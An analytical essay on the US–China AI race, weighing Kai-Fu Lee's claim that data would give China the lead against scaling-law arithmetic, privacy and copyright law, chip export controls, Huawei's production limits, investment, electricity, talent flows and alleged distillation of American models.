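Lee thought that AI had moved from an "era of discovery" to an "era of implementation". The discovery was deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI, in which a program finds patterns in a large number of examples. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, compared the new era to the time when people were learning to use electricity for lighting, cooking and running trains. The rest of his argument goes like this:

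1. AI research is public, so good engineers in either country can use the best methods, and China has plenty of good engineers.
2. When two companies use the same methods, the one with more data builds the better AI.
3. Chinese companies have more data. In an October 2018 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee estimated that they had three to four times as many users as American companies. They also recorded three to four times as much about each user, because Chinese people used their phones to pay in shops, order meals and rent bicycles. Together this made about ten times as much data.
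4. Privacy holds Chinese companies back less. Lee told McKinsey that most users in China would trade some privacy for convenience.
5. Chinese companies therefore build better AI products and make more money from them, and China eventually takes the lead.

Lee told a forum in Beijing that if data was the oil of the AI era, China was its Saudi Arabia. He also pointed to Chinese companies that he said were already the most valuable in speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and drones. CBBC, a council for British companies that trade with China, reports his estimate that Tencent and Alibaba had over a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal.

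Lee gave different dates for different claims. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports that at the same forum he expected China to be level with the United States in AI technology in five years. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reports his prediction that China could be ahead in AI for business in as few as two years. Lee's investment firm put its money almost entirely into China, so he had a stake in the forecasts, but he had also worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google and knew the industry in both countries well.

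His forecast depended on no one making another breakthrough as important as deep learning. If someone did, he expected the United States to lead again. He put the chance of an American company making one at less than 10%.

### How much more data helps

More data usually does improve AI, but by less and less. For language models, researchers describe this with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated a widely used one and got:

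L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the first term as the minimum loss, which remains because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent every pattern in language, and the third is the loss added when there is too little training text.

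For a model with 70 billion parameters, the second term is 0.081, and the formula gives these results:

| Training text | Loss from too little text | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 0.197 | 2.096 | |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.085 | 1.984 | 0.112 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.037 | 1.935 | 0.048 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 0.016 | 1.914 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in text helps only 43% as much as the one before. Lee's tenfold advantage would put a company well ahead of a rival with 100 billion tokens, but much less far ahead of one with 10 trillion.

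The extra text is also of little use without the chips to process it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training the same model on ten times as much text needs ten times as much computing. Suppose a laboratory has just enough chips to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and then obtains 10 trillion. To train on all of them with the same chips, it would have to shrink the model to 7 billion parameters, and the loss would rise from 1.984 to 2.035. It would do better to train the original model on the best tenth of the new text.

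This example is about language models, while Lee was thinking mostly of software that approves loans, recommends products or recognises faces. Those programs improve with data at their own rates, and a company with few examples may still gain a lot from more data. Small differences in loss can also correspond to noticeable differences in a language model's abilities.

The formula assumes that a model is trained on each piece of text only once. Developers who run short of good text reuse it several times, and Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to measure how well this works. A model can still learn from repeated text, but it also starts to memorise examples instead of learning general patterns. Each repetition does more harm than the last, and the harm starts after fewer repetitions in large models. In one test with 500 million tokens, a model trained on them ten times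 performed clearly worse than a model three times as large trained on them three times, though both used the same amount of computing.

Lovelace and colleagues conclude that good data, not computing, is now the bottleneck in training. If so, fresh data is most valuable to American companies, because they currently have the most chips.

### Whether China has more of the right data

Lee's estimate counts users and how much companies know about each of them. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, adds three other things that affect how useful data is for AI:

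| | What it means | Who was ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | Neither | WeChat had 1.1 billion users, Facebook 2.3 billion |
| Depth | How much companies record about each user | China | Phones record meals, journeys and shopping |
| Quality | Accuracy and orderly storage | United States | Its hospitals and companies digitised their records earlier |
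| Diversity | Variety of people and situations | United States | Its companies have users all over the world |
| Access | Ability to get data from public places | China | Cities share camera footage with companies |

The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* rates China and the United States as tied on the quantity of data. Lee had reached a different answer by comparing the two home markets, which leaves out most of Facebook's users because they are abroad. The diversity of the data matters too, because software trained on a billion Chinese faces may work poorly in Ethiopia or Norway. Sheehan called his ratings relatively subjective, and some are now out of date. For example, TikTok has since given a Chinese company users all over the world.

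China's best-supported advantage is in access to data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) examined whether government data helps companies develop commercial products. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A firm that works for the police can often train its software on police video. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

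Firms with police contracts might do well for reasons other than the data, such as the money or the political connections. The three economists therefore compared firms that had all won police contracts, some in areas with many surveillance cameras per person and others in areas with few. They measured how much new software each firm released before and after its first contract, and compared the change in the two groups. For example, if firms in areas with few cameras went from four products to six, and firms in areas with many cameras went from four to eight, the economists would attribute the two extra products to the data.

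The real effect was about that size, roughly two more commercial products over three years. The two groups had followed similar trends before they won their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. Beraja and colleagues also checked whether access to capital, reputation or ties with local government could explain the difference, and concluded that they could not.

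The study shows that state surveillance probably helped Chinese face recognition companies, as Lee would have expected. It does not show that the help put them ahead of American companies, because it compares Chinese firms only with each other. It also counts products without measuring how well they work. Face recognition is an unusually favourable case, since the police have huge amounts of the video it needs and private companies have no good substitute. For most other kinds of AI, the state has no comparably useful data to give companies.

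China's government can demand data from companies, but CSET's report *Messier than Oil* found that commercial data was unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations. Military systems need data from the environment they will work in, and records of meal deliveries, for example, do not help software recognise a submarine. For any given use, CSET expects the advantage to go to whichever country first has data that is clean, labelled and ready for training. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) likewise stresses the ability to process data and get the resulting models into military systems. By that standard the United States may have an advantage, since its forces have used AI in recent combat and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

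### What language models changed

Researchers at Google had already made the breakthrough that Lee thought unlikely. In June 2017, more than a year before his book came out, they published the transformer, the design that today's language models use. Its importance was not yet obvious, and in his October 2018 talk Lee said he had seen no breakthrough since deep learning. After American companies turned the transformer into products, Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, told The Wire China that the prediction of Chinese leadership "certainly seems to have been premature".

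Language models learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code, and the payment and bicycle records that Lee had in mind are of little use to them. Anyone can download public web pages, so a large home market no longer gives a company much of an advantage at this stage.

The web is often said to favour the United States because so much of it is in English, but the share of English depends on what is counted. W3Techs (2026) finds English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it knows. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, counts pages instead and puts English at 20% and Chinese at 19%. On the million most visited sites, however, it puts English at about 22% and Chinese at under 3%. Common Crawl, whose free copies of the web many developers use for training, acknowledges that English is overrepresented in them. This is partly because much Chinese writing is inside apps such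 as WeChat, which web crawlers cannot enter.

But Chinese laboratories can train on English pages too, so a lack of Chinese text does not stop their models from learning mathematics or programming. It may make American models a little worse at Chinese. Roach (2023), an economist at Yale, thought censorship was a bigger problem for China, because language models benefit from a free flow of ideas. Chinese developers have since come within months of the best American models, so censorship has not been a severe handicap, at least in subjects the government does not consider sensitive.

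Frontier developers have largely used up the open web, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). One replacement is synthetic data, which models produce themselves. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times, and a program can check the answers and keep the correct solutions for training. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go from games it played against itself, and Sheehan warned in 2019 that such methods could make data less important and chips and researchers more important. War on the Rocks points out that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, also reduces the need for a large dataset.

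Lee's argument still partly holds for user feedback, the other new source of data. A developer can learn from the questions people ask, the answers they reject and the corrections they make. China's use of AI rose from just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). American companies also have many users. Google said in October 2025 that it alone was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or more than 40 trillion a day.

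Neither figure measures feedback, because no one corrects most tokens. Chinese developers also lose some feedback by publishing their models. When an American company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba does not see what users type.

### Factories, robots and the state's data drive

AI developers have used up the open web, so the scarce data is now inside companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists industrial records, private databases, and readings from machines and sensors that never reach the internet. This is where China is most likely to have an advantage, because its manufacturing industry is huge. An AI that inspects welds or predicts when a machine will break down could learn a great deal from Chinese factory data.

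China's many factory robots may be less useful for training AI, since most only repeat programmed movements. A robot that folds laundry or packs a bag needs recordings of many different movements, and no collection of these is comparable in size to the text on the web. People have to make the recordings, often by guiding a robot by remote control. AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, did this with about a hundred robots and released more than a million recordings in 2025. But it published them for anyone to use, and a collection led by Google DeepMind had already passed a million in 2023.

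Chinese officials do not seem to think China has enough data. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation of an April draft policy, describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, above all for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Lee no longer puts data first. According to VentureBeat, he told a conference in October 2025 that China was ahead in robotics because of lower costs, better supply chains and quicker development, and he thought Chinese investors were more willing than American ones to fund robotics. Cheap robots could still give China a lead in data later. Lee's argument about phones may come to apply to robots if Chinese companies sell far more of them and the robots send back recordings of their work.

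The government is trying to speed this up. In 2020 it declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and in 2023 it set up a National Data Administration to build a market for it. Data exchanges let companies and public bodies sell datasets under state supervision. Since 2024, companies have been able to record data they own as an asset on their balance sheets. American accounting rules do not allow this for data a company generates itself.

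Much government data is also becoming available for training. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. The National Data Administration plans more sharing of both public and company data in 2026 (CCTV News, *National Data Administration*, 2026). Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026) describes a national platform, on trial since April, that will bring together data from different agencies. It also describes a June plan for datasets in 19 sectors, including health care, farming and public security.

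By official count, China had about 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling 400 petabytes in June 2025. By August 2026 it had 126,000, totalling 1,815 petabytes, according to GDN Online (2026). Ten trillion tokens of English text would take up only about 0.04 petabytes, so most of this must be images, video, scientific measurements and sensor readings. China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026), which is about 29,000 times as much as all the high-quality datasets together. People who cite China's raw data output as an advantage are therefore mostly counting data that nobody has prepared for training.

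These figures measure the volume of data, not whether it makes models better. The commission reports that low quality remains a problem and that private firms are reluctant to take part. Official exchanges handled only about 20% of data sales in 2024, up from less than 5% in 2021. As of 2023, government bodies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange, one of the largest. The official definition of a high-quality dataset also includes a "correct" viewpoint, a criterion unrelated to how well the data trains a robot.

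### Chinese law limits companies more than the state

In 2018, Lee noted that selling personal data was already a crime in China, and he expected the country to adopt a weaker version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect that May. China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in 2021.

On paper, this law is not much weaker than the GDPR for companies. They need a person's consent or another legal ground to use personal data, and separate consent for sensitive data such as face scans or medical records. European companies can often rely on their own "legitimate interests" instead of consent, but Chinese law doesn't allow this. Fines can reach 5% of a company's annual revenue, compared with 4% under the GDPR. Regulators have also enforced the law. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion)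 for breaking it and two other data laws.

The Data Security Law, also from 2021, classifies data by its importance to the economy and national security. Companies that hold "important" data face extra rules on how they handle it and may need a security review before they send it abroad. The commission says China's many interconnected data rules hinder the country's data market. Some data exchanges now help companies work out which data they may sell.

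China has had specific rules for generative AI since August 2023. Anyone who offers such a service to the public in China must train it on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal data where the law requires it, and try to make the data accurate and varied. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should reject any source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, which includes political content that the government forbids. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so laboratories have more freedom in research.

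State agencies, by contrast, can use personal data without consent when they need it for their legal duties, which Chinese law defines broadly. Hoffman writes that the Data Security Law requires the data exchanges to hand over data to the police and state security services on demand. People who describe China as a country without privacy limits are usually thinking of this surveillance, but companies that train AI do not automatically get the data that police can see. They get police data mainly by working for the police, as the firms in Beraja's study did.

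### American companies face copyright suits

American law is nearly the reverse. The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, only laws for particular areas, such as medical records and children's data, and a growing number of state laws. But the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to justify each system of personal records and limit how they use it, as CIGI's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* explains. American AI companies may therefore be freer than Chinese ones to use their customers' data, while the American government is less free than the Chinese government to use its citizens' data.

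Copyright law has cost American developers more than privacy law has. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims over the pirated books. Other lawsuits continue, and American courts have not decided when training generative AI on copyrighted work is legal.

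Chinese law does not clearly allow such training either, but the payouts have been much smaller. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou found an AI company liable because its service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. One case about pictures is weak evidence, but a Chinese developer probably has less to fear from lawsuits by authors and publishers than an American one.

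However, $1.5 billion is less than 0.25% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on AI in 2026. A large company can afford that, although it could ruin a small one. The greater risk is a court order that forces a developer to withdraw a model or stop using a whole category of text.

### What privacy rules cost

Nobody has measured how much China's privacy law slows its AI companies, but economists have studied the EU's GDPR. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than they otherwise would have. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the price of data.

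Small developers seem to have suffered most. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have mattered little, since few people used them, but it is hard to know in advance which new app will succeed.

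The effect on AI itself may be smaller. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied a company that tracks customers across travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company could no longer track about 12.5% of them, but it could follow the rest for longer. Its software predicted what customers would buy about as well as before.

The scaling law suggests why. Suppose a privacy law cut a developer's training text by 26%, the same as the fall in European firms' stored data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the loss would rise from 1.935 to 1.940. That increase is about a fifth of the reduction in loss the developer would get by going from 10 trillion tokens to 100 trillion. This example exaggerates the effect, because most web text is not personal data that a privacy law would prevent developers from using.

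Privacy rules can therefore harm start-ups and products that depend on personal records but make little difference to a frontier language model. The contrast between the two countries' rules is also less clear than Lee expected. Since he wrote, China has passed a strict privacy law for companies, while the United States still has no general one, and companies from both countries have to obey the GDPR when they serve Europeans.

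### How much of the gap data can explain

The United States leads in AI even though China has more phone users, so either the data advantage Lee described was too small to matter much for general-purpose AI, or other things outweighed it. The amount of text cannot explain much of the American lead either, because laboratories in both countries can download the same web pages, and with a given number of chips, extra text soon stops helping.

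Differences in the kind of data may explain more. Lee said in 2025 that American businesses would adopt AI faster because Chinese companies are not in the habit of paying for software subscriptions. American developers therefore see more of the long, difficult office and programming tasks that businesses will pay for. Many business contracts forbid training on customers' data, but a developer can still learn which tasks its models fail at and hire experts to write better examples. This would fit CAISI's results. Chinese models were nearly level with American ones in contest mathematics, where good problems and answers are public, but much weaker at hacking and at rewriting large programs.

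It would also fit China's strength in video models. ByteDance, which makes Seedance, owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin, so it has an enormous supply of short videos. Even for video, data is probably only part of the explanation, because Google also has a large supply from YouTube, which it owns.

No study has separated the effect of data from the effect of chips, and doing so cleanly may be impossible. Developers now make much of their best training data by running models repeatedly on hard problems, which takes a lot of computing power. A Chinese laboratory may therefore have too little of this data because it has too few chips to produce it.

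## How chips, money, electricity and talent affect the lead

The United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The figures come from a Bloomberg interview with a researcher whom the article does not name, so they are only a rough guide. The researcher also estimated that the computing power inside China comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally imported foreign chips and smuggled chips. That would mean Chinese-made chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

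A laboratory with more chips can train larger models and test more ideas. But according to the scaling law in the previous section, a laboratory with seven times as much computing power removes only about 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, even if it divides that power optimally between a larger model and more text.

If every laboratory's computing power grows fourfold a year, a country with a seventh as much as its rival is about 17 months behind in computing power. Most estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2026 were between two and eight months, so Chinese laboratories must be making up much of the difference through such means as better methods, chips rented abroad and distillation. They do this even though China spreads its chips over many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese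 companies with competitive models, while three American companies dominate the frontier.

### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The main changes have been these:

- **November 2023:** Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country.
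- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. In May the Trump administration says it will not enforce the rule.
- **December 2025:** Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
- **May 2026:** BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, reminds exporters that the 2023 requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.
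- **November 2026:** BIS extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The H200 decision loosened export controls the most. From January 2026, US officials considered export applications one by one for chips below certain limits, including a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The chips had to pass through the United States for laboratory tests and would presumably incur a 25% tariff there, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

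Beijing then held up most of the imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At full speed, 10,000 H200s would need about four months for a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. If a company could link all 600,000, the run would take about two days.

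On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion its data-centre business earned worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies got around the controls, often legally, by renting American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, or group of linked ones, that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier laboratory needs. Data centres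 that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. One suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Singapore and the United States are both investigating.

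Smuggling of controlled chips into China seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The researcher in EconoTimes' article could not tell whether it then declined or smugglers got better at hiding it. But the chips' price inside China has risen, which suggests fewer are getting through.

American policy remains hard to predict because it depends partly on diplomacy. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. When the new rule came out, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS is part of Lutnick's department.

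### Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is improving its products faster than it planned. In September 2026 it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the chip should arrive in early 2027 with a memory speed of 9,600 gigabytes a second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950. That speed would be well above the limit for an American licence. But memory speed is only part of a chip's performance, and Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer than the H200.

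Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said it could not make enough chips even for customers in China, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Huawei also cut the number of new chips it planned to link into a single system from 15,488 to 4,096. An expert quoted by SETN blamed limited factory capacity and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data.

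Chinese chips are still taking over their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate it. Analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* suggest that Chinese chips could reach a 90% share. But market share is a poor measure of progress here, because if Nvidia leaves and Huawei's output stays the same, Huawei's share rises while China gets fewer chips.

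### Whether controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance

Supporters of the controls can point to November 2026, when Tencent said it would delay its next model, Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, and Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Chinese chips could handle some of the work of running models, but training a frontier model required the most advanced processors.

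Critics, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that China should keep its access to American chips, because losing it would force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which could spend the money on developing better chips. There is evidence for this too. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that by the end of June it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training, and Alibaba says it will train its next model on Chinese chips. But a model can be popular on OpenRouter because it is cheap, without being near the frontier.

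Beijing's handling of the H200 weakens both arguments. China could have had hundreds of thousands more American chips in 2026 if its own government had let them in, so American controls did not cause the whole shortage. China also kept pursuing self-reliance after the controls were loosened, contrary to what Huang's argument would suggest. Chinese leaders apparently accepted slower AI development for now to build a stronger chip industry.

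Export controls on chips can slow China's AI progress for several years and still speed up the growth of its chip industry, so the dispute over them is partly about timing. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 will care most about how many chips China has before then. Over 20 years, an independent Chinese chip industry could matter more. How soon China gets one also depends on the separate controls on chipmaking tools, which hold back Huawei's suppliers. Some US senators want to make the Netherlands and Japan match the American limits on those tools.

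### What a crisis over Taiwan would do

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan. According to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but finds that their advanced chips depend entirely on Taiwanese factories. This is a slight exaggeration, because TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, but that plant could not replace the ones in Taiwan.

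A blockade or war would stop most deliveries of new chips, which American companies need to keep increasing their computing power, but they could still use the chips they already have. China would lose its remaining supply of Nvidia chips, but Huawei could keep producing its own as long as it had enough memory and working machinery. The United States would therefore keep its lead at first, while China's computing power would probably grow faster from a much lower level.

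China would need years to catch up in computing power even if the United States stopped adding any. In this scenario, the United States stays at 70 units. China starts with 10, of which 3.3 come from Chinese-made chips, and only that part grows, doubling every year. China has about 60 units after four years and passes the United States in the fifth. Huawei's supply problems make even this pace doubtful. Capturing TSMC's factories would not help China much, because they need equipment, spare parts and materials from the United States, Europe and Japan.

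### Money

According to the Stanford index, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. Companies spend this money mainly on chips, data centres and researchers. The trend also favours the United States, because corporate investment in AI worldwide doubled in 2025 to $581.7 billion and the United States attracts most of the private money.

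The comparison leaves out a lot of Chinese money. The index separately estimates that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year. Even if the funds had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, adding the resulting $18 billion a year to the private figure would still leave the United States ahead by about nine to one.

The comparison of private investment also leaves out what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba's planned $18 billion a year is more than all the private investment counted for China. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about 36 times as much as Alibaba in 2026, so the comparison omits even more American spending. The true ratio may be well below 23 to one, partly because a dollar buys more engineering and construction in China, but no plausible correction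 would close the gap.

Chinese state funding has drawbacks too. CSIS finds that the government usually subsidises whole industries, which creates many competitors and lowers their profits. About a third of subsidised industries receive support for only one year, and this unpredictability makes private investors more cautious. American funding, by contrast, depends on investors who expect AI to pay off soon. If they lost confidence, American companies would have to cut their spending, while a Chinese ministry could continue.

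As long as Chinese laboratories cannot buy the chips they want, more money would help them less than these figures suggest. Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia is an example.

### Electricity

China has a clear lead in electricity. It generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to CSIS, nearly a third of the world's total and more than twice as much as the United States. In 2024 it added another 250 terawatt-hours. The Stanford index puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, so they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year running constantly at full power. China's 2024 increase could have supplied nearly all of that.

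In the United States, a new data centre may wait years for a connection to the grid, so some companies build their own gas power plants. These delays could slow American growth and will matter more as data centres get larger.

Abundant power also helps China make up for weaker chips, since a company can use more of them and accept a higher electricity bill. Suppose a training run takes 100,000 American chips twelve days and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The run uses about 40 gigawatt-hours. If Chinese chips needed three times as much electricity for the same work, the run would use 120 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.001% of what China generates in a year. But the company would also need more chips, which Huawei cannot yet supply. For now, China is short of chips rather than power, while American companies can get the chips but may struggle to get enough electricity to run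 them.

### Talent

China trains more of the world's top AI researchers than any other country, but many of them work in the United States. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which counted authors at a leading AI conference, found that 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. Yet 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China, so by 2022 China was keeping or attracting a much larger share.

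The United States has since become less attractive. According to the Stanford index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025, so the decline from 2017 to 2024 was about 45%. These figures cover only new arrivals, not the people already working in American laboratories, so the effect on American models will take time to appear. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models probably made the country less attractive still.

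Chinese research is also getting stronger. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, while Chinese organisations released 30. A talented researcher with few chips can publish an influential idea that an American laboratory with more chips may be the first to use at full scale.

### What distillation can explain

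American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories also get ahead by copying. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude models, an accusation it had already made against three other companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's minimum counts: 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

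On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026). The agencies said the distillation dated back to at least late 2024 and had also targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. The companies allegedly used middlemen to hide where requests came from, bought subscriptions in bulk, and extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra.

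Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, could explain why Chinese models catch up quickly without getting ahead. Training on an American model's solutions takes less time and far fewer chips than finding them by trial and error. But a Chinese laboratory can start only once it has access to the American model, and by then the American laboratory is working on the next one. Distillation also offers no direct way to surpass the model being copied. To do that, the Chinese laboratory needs its own research, or enough chips to train its model on hard problems by trial and error.

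The copied text is small compared with a model's training data. If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges contain about 58 billion tokens, or 0.6% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Chinese laboratories therefore still have to do most of the pretraining themselves. The copied answers are most useful in post-training, where a small amount of very good material can make a large difference.

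The history of the gap doesn't show how much distillation matters. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index shows the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then growing to nine by November. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that the American agencies describe, and the gap widened during those campaigns. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. Even SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, warns that the narrowing does not prove distillation was the cause.

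In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China could achieve with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling and other means. If Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, a slowdown by American laboratories would soon leave Chinese laboratories with nothing better to copy. They would then slow down too, unless their own research could carry them past the American models. This partly answers the fear that China would overtake any American laboratory that paused.

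### Where the nine-month estimate comes from

In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in its headline that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The figure probably comes from an internal DeepSeek estimate made in October, which The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) had reported a day earlier. DeepSeek's researchers thought they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

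The estimate is therefore conditional and concerns only one company. It implies that the researchers thought distillation was saving them between three and six months. They know better than outsiders how they train their models, but the report does not explain how they measured the gap. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was already eight months behind in April, so nine months would be a large change only from DeepSeek's own, smaller estimate of the gap.

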